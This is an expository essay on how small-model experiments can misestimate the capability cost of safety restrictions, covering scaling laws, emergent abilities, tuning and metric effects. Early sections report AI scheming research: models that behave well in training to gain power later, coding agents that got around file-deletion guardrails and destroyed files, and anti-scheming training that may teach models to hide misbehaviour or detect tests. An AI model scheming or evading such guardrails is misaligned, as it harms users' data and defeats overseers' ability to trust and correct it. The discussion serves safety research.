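# Emergent Abilities, Inverse Scaling and the Cost of Safety Restrictions Estimated from Small Models

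## What a small-scale estimate of a safety cost is, and how scale can mislead it

A small-scale estimate of a safety cost is a forecast of how much capability a large AI model would lose if its developer trained it under a safety rule. Developers make the forecast by training small models with and without the rule and comparing the results, a method researchers call ablation. The forecast depends on the assumption that small and large models respond to the rule in the same way, but in some well-documented cases they do not.

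### Scheming and the restrictions proposed against it

Researchers propose many of these rules to make scheming less likely. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word for a model that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later for itself or other AIs. Such a model knows it is in training, has a goal beyond its current task, and does what its trainers reward so that it can pursue that goal later. Carlsmith's subjective probability of scheming was about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model trained by ordinary methods. His main reason is that a very wide range of goals would give a model reason to behave well in training, whereas a model that behaves well without scheming must have much more specific goals. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to mean covert misalignment. Its examples include coding agents that got around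 guardrails against deleting files, causing the loss of important ones.

The obvious remedy is to train the behaviour away. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains that a model that stops misbehaving may have stopped scheming or may have learned to hide it better, and that the two look the same from outside. In OpenAI's tests, training against covert actions cut their rate in o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but it also made models more aware of when they were being tested, which may account for part of the drop.

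Researchers are therefore interested in changing the conditions under which scheming could develop. A training restriction is a safety rule on data, architecture or reward that forbids something a developer would otherwise do. A developer can filter the training text so that the model never reads about a chosen subject, such as how laboratories test and monitor their models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this technique by removing medical knowledge. A developer can also keep the model's reasoning in readable text, where a monitor can check it, and forgo architectures that reason in internal numerical states. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) ask developers to weigh this choice. Or a developer can reward each step that an overseer approves instead of the final outcome, as in *MONA* (2025),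 so that training gives the model no incentive to learn opaque strategies whose benefits come many steps later.

All of these may make the model worse at something. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) states that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement and takes little away from general capabilities. A wrong estimate of this loss can therefore determine whether anyone uses the technique.

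### The cost is a difference between two models

Capability cost is what the restricted model does worse than the best unrestricted model trained with the same compute, where compute means the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. With S for the score on some test of ability, it is

cost = S(best unrestricted model) − S(restricted model)

with both models at the target scale, the size and compute at which the developer wants to know the answer. The word "best" matters here. Against a badly tuned unrestricted model almost any restriction looks cheap.

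König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, express the same idea in terms of causal inference. They start from a recipe, the full set of training choices, and define the effect of a change as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. The definition uses expected outcomes because two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds give slightly different models. The capability cost is the negative of this effect.

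Other definitions are in use, often under the names "alignment tax" and "safety tax". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts a model's score after safety training from its score before. That works for a procedure applied at the end of training, but a model trained without the filtered text has no earlier score to compare with, so measuring the effect of a data filter requires two separate models, one trained with the filter and one without. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measures the tax at a fixed level of safety. This is useful because a restriction that does nothing for safety may well not lower the score.

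Nobody computes the difference directly at the frontier, because training two of the largest models is too expensive and the result would come too late. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that it is typically feasible to train the largest models only once. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of thumb, compute is six times parameters times tokens, which comes to about 6·10^23 operations, or FLOPs. A model with 400 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens needs about thirty thousand times less. A developer also has to settle the data and the architecture before the large run begins, and one who trained both large models to learn the cost of the restriction would already have paid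 for both.

### What the small runs measure

Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, a reward signal scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. When the reward comes from people's judgements of which answer is better, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

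The standard measure for the first stage is the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of held-out text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2.8 corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 6% on the right token, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%.

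This quantity falls with scale in a regular way. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

- L is the predicted pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes, because text itself is partly unpredictable.
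- a/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of finite size. The constant a sets how large it is and the exponent α how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- b/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text, with b and β in the same roles.

The last two terms together are the reducible loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the data badly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded the results. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, a = 482, α = 0.348, b = 2085 and β = 0.366. With these values, the formula gives losses of about 2.81 for the small model above and 1.97 for the large one. The reducible loss falls from 0.99 to 0.16.

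Now suppose that a restriction adds 0.02 to the loss at every model size. That is 2% of the small model's reducible loss, which is easy to dismiss, but about 13% of the large model's.

Loss is about the most predictable quantity in the field. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But they also cite several reports that a fitted scaling law holds only while the composition of the training data stays the same. A data filter changes that composition, so the filtered recipe needs its own fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

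### Abilities that do not follow the loss

Developers care about what a model can do, and some abilities do not improve steadily as the loss improves. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so, on their account, nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' curve. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that this definition is still the most used.

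One of their curves shows arithmetic: addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit ones. They plotted accuracy against training compute for GPT-3, OpenAI's model family of 2020. Over several orders of magnitude of compute the accuracy stays close to zero. At 2·10^22 FLOPs, which is the version with 13 billion parameters, it jumps. Google's LaMDA family shows the same shape with the jump at 10^23 FLOPs and 68 billion parameters, and that difference is worth keeping in mind, because it means that the point of emergence belongs to the recipe as much as to the task. Wei and colleagues are explicit about this. They list 14 tasks on which LaMDA at 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 at 175 billion were near chance while PaLM, a later Google model, did better with only 62 billion. (Researchers dispute how much of such a jump comes from scoring answers as wholly right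 or wholly wrong.)

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task falls as models grow. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, larger GPT-3 models repeated those misconceptions more often than smaller ones.

### Four ways to get the cost wrong

Suppose a developer in 2020 wanted to know whether a data filter would damage arithmetic, and trained two one-billion-parameter models, one on filtered text and one on everything. Both would have scored about zero on the test above, which is chance level. The measured cost would also be about zero, but this wouldn't show whether the filter damages arithmetic, because neither model had any arithmetic ability to lose. More runs would not fix this floor effect and would only make the estimate look more precise. König and colleagues make the general point that small models below the threshold of an emergent behaviour cannot,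 by definition, be used to study it.

**The restricted model crosses the threshold later.** The small runs may show a real difference in loss that the developer wrongly dismisses as small. Take the restriction that adds 0.02, and suppose that some ability appears only once the loss falls below 1.98 (a number chosen for the example). The unrestricted large model has the ability, with a loss of 1.97, but the restricted one, at 1.99, does not. The restricted model would gain the ability with more compute, so the restriction only delays it, but at the target scale the developer has a model without it. The developer could not have predicted this from a gap of 0.02 between losses near 2.8 in the small runs.

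**The effect can change sign as models grow.** Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which instruction finetuning, which is extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse but improved models of about 100 billion. A trend fitted only to the small models would have suggested that finetuning harms large ones too. The size at which finetuning starts to help wasn't fixed either. Shortly afterwards, another group got the benefit from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

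**The ranking of recipes can change with scale.** A safety cost is measured against the best unrestricted recipe, which may be different for small and large models. Suppose one recipe has the model-size term above, 482/N^0.348, and a rival has 259/N^0.32, with everything else in the scaling law equal. At 400 million parameters, the rival's loss is lower by about 0.03. The two are equal near 5 billion parameters, and at 70 billion the rival's loss is higher. A developer who chose the rival as the unrestricted baseline from small runs would therefore be measuring the cost at 70 billion against a recipe that is no longer the best.

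Something similar happened to the whole field, although the cause was a flawed extrapolation rather than a crossing of this kind. Earlier scaling work, based mostly on smaller models, had advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on model size. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fit that advice. Chinchilla used the same compute but was a quarter of the size and trained on at least four times the data, and Hoffmann and colleagues found it better on a large range of tasks. Any safety cost measured against a Gopher-style baseline would have been too low, because a better unrestricted model was available for the same compute.

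### The error runs in both directions

Canale argues that small runs will tend to hide safety costs. He supposes that the burden of keeping a model safe, which can be measured by capability cost among other ways, is a sum of parts that grow with model size at different rates. The slow-growing parts can make up most of the total in small models, but the fastest-growing part dominates in large ones. A trend fitted to small models therefore underestimates how fast the burden grows in large ones, and Canale proves this for any sum of power laws with positive coefficients. In his toy model, the fastest-growing part that developers correct has an exponent of 1.15, while a fit to the visible sizes gives 0.91. He chose those numbers for illustration, and he found no earlier paper that measures such a burden directly against model size, so whether real costs have this form remains an open question.

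The best-known measurement shows how small models can overstate the cost for larger ones. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to Anthropic models of various sizes and compared their average accuracy on seven standard language tests before and after. The small models got worse on a wide variety of tests, and the paper calls their alignment taxes "severe". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when they had to answer without worked examples, and their accuracy held steady when they were given some. The researchers warn in a footnote that alignment work on small models alone could lead to erroneous conclusions about larger ones.

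I would not stretch that result too far.

It compares each model with its own earlier state, not with an unrestricted model given the same compute. RLHF also comes after pretraining, so a data filter or a rule on architecture may have quite different effects. Canale's literature review lists no study in which the alignment tax grows with scale, but most of the comparisons he reviews involve two to five model sizes within one family.

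A failure at one scale can also lead people to wrongly blame a design choice. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be responsible. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. If the architecture had been a safety restriction, its estimated cost would have included the loss of an ability that a larger model gained anyway.

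An overestimate of the safety cost is harder to detect than an underestimate. A developer who underestimates the cost may notice when the large model turns out weaker than forecast. But a developer who drops the restriction because of an overestimate will have no large restricted model to check the forecast against.

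## Setting up the small comparison, and when the better recipe changes with scale

An unfair small comparison can make a restriction that barely hurts performance seem to hurt it a lot, even before scale has any effect. The runs should differ only in the restriction, but this is hard to arrange because a change in data or architecture usually also changes which training settings work best.

### What to hold equal

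Capability cost is a comparison between models trained with the same compute, so the small runs must match in compute too. A filter that removes a tenth of the training text leaves the restricted model with a tenth fewer tokens, unless the developer replaces it with other text. If there will be text to spare at the target scale, the developer should add replacement text to the small restricted run. If the large run will need all the available text, the shortage is part of the capability cost, and the small run should reproduce it, for example by repeating some of its text.

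When a restriction applies to architecture, matching the number of parameters isn't enough. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures at several sizes, including the Universal Transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. Its mid-sized version has 127 million parameters, against 223 million for the ordinary transformer (the architecture behind most language models), but it needs nearly 1.8 times the arithmetic for one pass over its input. At equal parameter counts, the Universal Transformer would use roughly three times the compute.

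Results also vary with the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models with three seeds each and found that for some recipes, on most tasks, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy. With that much noise, the difference between one restricted and one unrestricted run has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a single pair of runs provides almost no evidence about a one-point loss in accuracy. Using three seeds on each side reduces the standard deviation to 1.6 points, and reducing it to half a point takes 32 on each side.

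Tuning is harder to equalize because the same hyperparameters can suit one recipe and not the other. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into each step). Giving every model in a comparison the same hyperparameters can therefore favor one recipe, although many researchers do this and consider it fair.

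Suppose a restriction adds 0.02 to the loss when each model trains at its own best learning rate. Suppose also that the restricted model's best learning rate is twice the unrestricted model's, and that a learning rate wrong by a factor of two adds 0.04 to either model's loss. If both models train at the unrestricted model's best rate, the restriction appears to add 0.06, three times its true effect. If both train at the restricted model's best rate, the restriction appears to lower the loss by 0.02. In practice the shared rate will often come from earlier work on the unrestricted recipe, so the comparison will probably make the restriction look worse than it is more often than better.

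Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, observed a reversal like this. They trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 125 million parameters, on DCLM, a large corpus of filtered web text, and separately on a version of DCLM from which they had removed repeated text more strictly. They used two similar learning rates, both close to the best and typical of what practitioners choose. The original DCLM gave the better model at the lower rate, in loss and on five benchmarks, but the stricter version did at the slightly higher rate. A safety filter also removes text from a corpus, so there is no obvious reason why a comparison involving one couldn't reverse in the same way.

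Their explanation starts from a single training step. The change in the loss on held-out text is approximately

ΔL ≈ −η (g_val · g_train) + (η²/2) g_trainᵀ H g_train

- η is the learning rate.
- g_train is the gradient of the loss on the training data. The step moves the parameters in the opposite direction.
- g_val is the gradient of the loss on the held-out text. The product g_val · g_train is large when learning from the training data also helps with the held-out text.
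- H is the Hessian, which describes how the held-out loss curves around the current parameters.

Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term, the benefit, and quadruples the second, which is usually a penalty. A dataset with both a larger benefit and a larger penalty than another can therefore do better at a low learning rate and worse at a higher one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that each dataset should have its own tuning. Their argument is partly about how companies work: a data team picks the dataset from small runs with fixed settings, and then a training team tunes the large model for the dataset it receives. If the large model will get its own settings, a comparison that denies them to the small one answers the wrong question. For a safety restriction, measured in loss, the quantity to estimate is

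cost = min_λ L(restricted, λ) − min_λ L(unrestricted, λ)

where λ stands for a choice of hyperparameters and the minimum runs over all the choices the developer could afford to try. The two models get equal tuning effort and may end up with different settings. Wang and colleagues also varied batch size, weight decay and the number of tokens per parameter, and found the ranking of datasets most sensitive to the learning rate. A developer who can tune only one setting for each recipe should probably tune that one.

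### Small models need the most tuning

Small models are much more sensitive to bad hyperparameter settings than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models from 4 million to 268 million parameters, setting seven hyperparameters at random for each run. They fitted a scaling law to the best results at 4 to 34 million parameters and tested whether it predicted the larger models' results. Earlier researchers had reported that laws based on models below about 100 million parameters were unreliable.

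The outcome depended on how many configurations they tried at each size. With 4, there was no visible scaling law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting a model's parameters all gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the largest model by 98%, but the law was recognizable without it.

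Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four random configurations therefore has about a 28% chance of getting at least one that close at the smaller size and about a 73% chance at the larger.

Even 0.1 bits per character is not very close. At four or five characters per token, it is about 0.3 in per-token loss, fifteen times the 0.02 in the example above. The mathematics in the paper gives a rough estimate of the shortfall after a longer search. In the simplest case, scores in the region near the optimum are evenly spread, and the best of M runs in that region falls short of the optimum by an average of 1/(M+1) of the region's width. If the region at 4 million parameters is 0.1 bits per character wide and holds 8%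 of configurations, about five of 64 random configurations fall in it, and the average shortfall is about 0.05 per token. With 256 configurations, it is about 0.015.

The search for each recipe's best configuration falls somewhat short, and the two shortfalls cancel only if they are equal. Chance makes them differ by about as much as the shortfall itself. Even a few hundred configurations per recipe may therefore be too few to measure an effect of 0.02 in the smallest models, although they are enough to show a scaling law.

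A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, and one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 such runs. Lourie and colleagues also derive how to divide a budget of runs among model sizes.

Equal tuning effort can still make the comparison unfair, because some recipes are harder to tune than others. The paper measures this difficulty by the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly how many independent directions in the space of settings matter near the optimum. If that number is γ, the shortfall after M runs shrinks like M^(−2/γ). A search that takes 100 runs with two effective hyperparameters takes about 14 with one and about 860 with three. If a restriction adds an effective hyperparameter, the restricted model will be further from its best after the same number of runs, and the comparison will overstate the restriction's cost.

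It seems best to search each recipe's hyperparameters until more runs stop improving it, and to report separately how many runs that took. Difficulty of tuning counts against a recipe if it persists at the target scale, where a developer can make very few attempts. But Lourie and colleagues found that the effective number of hyperparameters generally falls to one as models grow, so a difficulty seen at 4 million parameters may well have disappeared long before the target scale.

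### A shortcut that gives the order but not the cost

Searching hundreds of settings for every candidate dataset takes a lot of compute, even with small models. Wang and colleagues reduce the compute needed by training the small models with a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual, about 10^−5 to 10^−6. At such rates the second term in the formula above almost vanishes, so the first term determines how the datasets rank.

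They tested this on 23 datasets, which differed in their mix of sources, quality filters and removal of repeated text. They tuned each large model for its own dataset and used more than 20,000 training runs in total. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. At standard learning rates, the rankings from all three small models had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned large models. At learning rates under 10^−4, all three correlations were above 0.92. A developer who kept only the top datasets from the standard small runs could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset would have given.

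They also prove, for a simplified class of models, that training a wide enough model with a small enough learning rate gives the same ranking of two datasets as training an infinitely wide one. The experiments cover only models of up to a billion parameters, trained on each text once.

The method has a more basic limitation when used to estimate a safety cost. A model trained at a tiny learning rate is far from fully trained, so the gap between two such models is not the same as the gap between two well-tuned ones. A developer can use the method to judge which of two filters is likely to do less damage, but not how much damage either does. The ranking also depends on how closely the training text resembles the held-out text. A filter that removes a subject will rank badly if the held-out text contains a lot of that subject, even if the developer doesn't want to keep it.

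### How often the order changes

Even if the small comparison is fair, the recipe that is better at small scale may be worse at large scale, which is called a rank reversal. Magnusson and colleagues ran the most extensive test of this for datasets, training 1,050 models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that was better at a small size was also better at a billion parameters. At 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. There are 300 pairs of datasets, so the ranking at 150 million parameters was wrong for about 60 of them.

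The billion-parameter runs used only about 44 times the compute of the 150-million-parameter runs, since every model got 100 tokens per parameter and compute therefore grows with the square of model size. A frontier model can use many thousands of times the compute of a small comparison. The average also includes pairs of very different datasets, which are easy to rank. A filtered corpus and its unfiltered original are usually much more alike, so noise can more easily change their order.

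It isn't clear how many of the errors were real reversals. Magnusson and colleagues point out that a ranking at one size can never predict a crossing, so a success rate of 80% implies that crossings are fairly uncommon. Yet the curves they observed crossed often, and they found it hard to tell true crossings from noise in the evaluations. Extrapolating a fitted curve for each dataset could in principle predict a crossing, but none of the eight methods they tried led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute.

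Wang and colleagues object that the DataDecide models of each size all used the same training configuration for every dataset. The 80% may therefore describe how well one fixed configuration predicts another, and agreement between the small and large models could be higher or lower if the large ones were tuned.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of different sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six kinds of test text. Across the datasets, the losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, using 175 times less compute. Models with 40 million parameters used 370 times less compute, but their losses tracked those of the largest models poorly on two question-answering test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The ten datasets included single sources such as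 Wikipedia, so some of the differences between them were probably large and easy to reproduce at a small scale.

The ranking of architectures seems to change with scale more readily. Tay and colleagues trained over 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best architecture at one scale was often not the best at another. The table below shows some of their results. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which higher scores are better, and the last column gives the number of arithmetic operations in one pass at the "large" size, relative to the ordinary transformer.

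| Architecture | Loss, tiny | Loss, large | SuperGLUE, tiny | SuperGLUE, large | Relative compute, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.47 | 1.61 | 56.9 | 78.3 | 1.0 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.62 | 57.1 | 77.1 | 1.4 |
| Dynamic convolution | 2.46 | 1.82 | 48.9 | 58.5 | 2.3 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.73 | 1.67 | 56.1 | 73.4 | 0.8 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.16 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 1.0 |

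The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, is slightly ahead of the ordinary transformer at the tiny size and slightly behind at the large size. At the next size up, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, it trails by 0.06 in loss and 3.2 points on SuperGLUE. Dynamic convolution replaces attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each word to the others, with filters over neighbouring words. At the tiny size, its loss is no higher than the ordinary transformer's. At the large size, its loss is 0.21 higher, although it uses more than twice the compute per pass. If a safety rule had required dynamic convolution, comparing losses at the tiny size would have missed nearly all of the drop in performance.

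Of the architectures in the table, the Universal Transformer is probably the most similar to those that a rule on readable reasoning would forbid. It trails the ordinary transformer by 0.26 at the tiny size but by only 0.06 at the large one. Forbidding it would not have reduced performance at either size, but the tiny models alone would have made it look far too weak to compete.

These results are old, and the experiment has the weakness that Wang and colleagues describe: every architecture had the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and number of steps. Some of the apparent reversals may belong to the shared settings. A gap of 0.21 looks too large for that explanation, but one of 0.02 doesn't. (Recipes for reinforcement learning can change places with scale too.)

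### An example of two crossing curves

It doesn't take much of a difference in slope to reverse an order. Suppose that the two models have the same irreducible loss and that their reducible losses are

- unrestricted: 1.00 · C^−0.15
- restricted: 1.05 · C^−0.16

where C is compute in multiples of the small run. At C = 1, the restricted model's reducible loss is 5% higher. The ratio of the two losses is 1.05 · C^−0.01, which equals 1 when C = 1.05^100, or about 130. Beyond that, the restricted model is better.

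| Compute, in multiples of the small run | Unrestricted | Restricted | Restricted minus unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | +0.050 |
| 10 | 0.708 | 0.726 | +0.018 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 0.503 | +0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.355 | 0.348 | −0.007 |
| 30,000 | 0.213 | 0.202 | −0.011 |

A developer who saw only the first row would record a 5% loss in performance and might drop the restriction, although it would have made the model slightly better at the target scale.

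If we swap the labels, the restricted model follows 1.00 · C^−0.15 and the unrestricted one follows 1.05 · C^−0.16. In the small comparison, the restriction now lowers the loss by 0.05. The restricted model is still ahead at ten times the compute, and the two are practically tied at a hundred times. Everything the developer has measured suggests that the restriction either lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. But at 30,000 times the compute, the restricted model's loss is 0.011 higher, which is more than 5% of the reducible loss. The warning sign in the smaller runs was the restricted model's shrinking lead, which fell from 5% to under 3% and then to almost nothing.

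The curves cross at r^(1/d) times the compute of the small run, where r is the ratio of the two losses at the small scale and d is the difference between the exponents. The crossing point is very sensitive to these numbers. If d were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the curves would cross at about 11 times the compute of the small run, and if it were 0.005, at about 17,000 times. Few small experiments can measure an exponent to within 0.005, so a developer may be able to tell that two curves are converging but have little idea where they will meet.

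### When the irreducible loss decides the winner

The example assumed that the two recipes have the same irreducible loss. Without that assumption, the prediction for very large models may depend almost entirely on each recipe's irreducible loss, which is the hardest part of the scaling law to measure with small runs.

Lourie and colleagues ran into this when they used small models to revisit the question of where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a manageable range. The original 2017 design put them after each block's output had been added back to its input, an arrangement called post-norm. Pre-norm puts them before the block's computation. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, whose advantage shows most in deep models that are expensive to train.

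The team trained pre-norm and post-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They tried 128 configurations of pre-norm at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried about 512 configurations at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. The experiment used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they tested.

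Beyond those sizes, which design won depended on how the team fitted the curves. Post-norm appeared to win eventually if each design had its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead if the two shared one. As compute grows, the reducible parts of both losses shrink towards zero, so the comparison comes down to two estimates of the irreducible loss. Those estimates are poor. When the team fitted the same kind of law to separate samples of runs, with 128 runs at each of four small sizes, the irreducible loss varied wildly between samples. In the crossing example above, an error of only 0.011 in one of the two irreducible losses would cancel the restricted model's lead at 30,000 times the compute.

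Sharing the irreducible loss makes sense for two similar architectures trained on the same text, because that text is equally unpredictable for both. It makes less sense when the architecture limits what a model can represent, since more compute may never remove that limit. It is also doubtful for a data filter, because a model that has never read about a subject may level off at a much higher loss on text about it than a model that has, however large both become.

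### Telling a tuning artefact from a real crossing

Bad tuning can make small-scale results look exactly as they would if the two models' loss curves were about to cross. Suppose a restriction doesn't raise the loss of a well-tuned model at any size, but the shared learning rate suits the restricted model badly. At the smallest size, this leaves its reducible loss 5% too high. Larger models are less sensitive to their settings, so the excess might be 2.6% with ten times the compute and 0.3% with a hundred times. These are the same gaps as in the first three rows of the crossing table. A developer who extended the trend would expect the restricted model to have the lower loss beyond about 130 times the compute, when in fact it would only match the unrestricted model. Curve-fitting can't distinguish the two explanations, because the losses up to that point are the same under both.

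More tuning can help show whether a gap between two recipes comes from poor tuning or from the recipes themselves. The developer should sweep the learning rate for each recipe at each size and check that the best value is not at the edge of the range. If a longer search shrinks the gap in the smallest models, at least part of the gap came from tuning. If both recipes stop improving and the gap stays the same, the recipes are more likely the cause.

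Lourie and colleagues also examine the spread of results from a random search. They expect the scores near the best one to follow a distribution they call the noisy quadratic, and they treat its absence as a sign that the search has missed the optimum. The distribution appeared readily with pre-norm but only among the very best runs with post-norm, where many configurations clustered around a worse loss even in the larger models.

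A further test is to leave the largest trained size out of the fit and check whether the curves predict its loss. The pre-norm law did this very well. The post-norm law did less well, and the researchers thought more tuning would improve it. That casts some doubt on post-norm's apparent advantage at large scale. Poorly tuned small models have losses that are too high, which makes the fitted curve fall too steeply and the recipe look better at large scale than it is.

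The pattern of leads across model sizes can also help, because two power laws with the same irreducible loss cross at most once. In experiments by Tay and colleagues, a transformer variant with gated linear units led the ordinary transformer on SuperGLUE at the three smallest sizes, trailed it by 4 points at the large size, and led again by 1.4 points at the largest. At the large size, the variant trailed even though its pretraining loss was lower. An unlucky or badly tuned run is a more plausible explanation than two crossings, and repeating the large size with new seeds would be the way to check.

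Even a crossing that passes all these checks is a crossing in loss, and it may not carry over to abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, and they confirmed this for pre-norm and post-norm on a few tasks. They warn that the correspondence breaks when the data changes, as it does when a data filter is applied. It may not hold for every architecture either. Tay and colleagues enlarged the MLP-Mixer, which has no attention in the part that reads the input, from 67 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Its loss improved from 2.15 to 1.61, but its average score on the GLUE language tasks fell from 65 to 57.

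## Choosing what to measure: whether sudden abilities are produced by the metric

A developer's choice of metric can decide whether a comparison of small models finds any loss of ability, because the same answers can make two models look equal on one metric and clearly different on another. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported emergent abilities arise because models improve smoothly with scale but the researcher's metric makes the improvement look like a jump. If they are right, a developer whose small models all score zero can often find the missing difference by scoring the same answers with another metric, though no metric will help if the ability is absent at that scale.

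### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

The argument starts from the pretraining loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose that the loss on the tokens of a correct answer falls smoothly too. The probability p that the model gets one of these tokens right is e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer has n tokens and that the researcher gives credit only if all of them are right, a metric known as exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent of one another, then

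exact match ≈ p^n

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ n(1 − p)

If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises exact match from 3% to 33% to 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls linearly with p, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, behaves roughly like this expected number.

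Published results on three-digit addition show how much the choice of metric matters. Berti and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion, which looks like a sudden leap. If the answer is three digits long and each digit is one token, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per digit rises about 22 points between the first two models, which are slightly more than one doubling apart in size, and 50 points between the last two, which are nearly four doublings apart. It therefore rose no faster per doubling over the range where the leap appeared.

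Multiple-choice tests produce jumps for a different reason. The model usually gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. A model can therefore improve for a long time without gaining a point, then gain the whole point when the correct option becomes the most probable.

Small test sets make jumps in ability look sharper. A test with 1,000 questions has no score between 0 and 0.1%, so a model that would get one question in 5,000 right usually scores zero and seems to lack the ability. Researchers also tend to have few large models to plot. If one model has 7 billion parameters and the next has 175 billion, a steady improvement between them can look like a sudden jump.

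### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on the four GPT-3 models then open to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low and then jumped as the models grew. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily. They also generated more test questions to measure very low accuracies, and found that every model did better than chance even on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^n predicts.

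Their second test used BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 language tasks, many of them scored with several metrics. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence for any combination of task and model family. The researchers also examined a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, and found that more than 92% of the entries used either exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. That percentage is striking only if these two metrics account for a much smaller share of all BIG-Bench scores, since the most widely used metrics would make up most of such a list anyway.

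Changing the metric on a fixed task is more informative. The researchers took tasks on which the LaMDA models showed a jump in the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), summed over the options, so lower is better.

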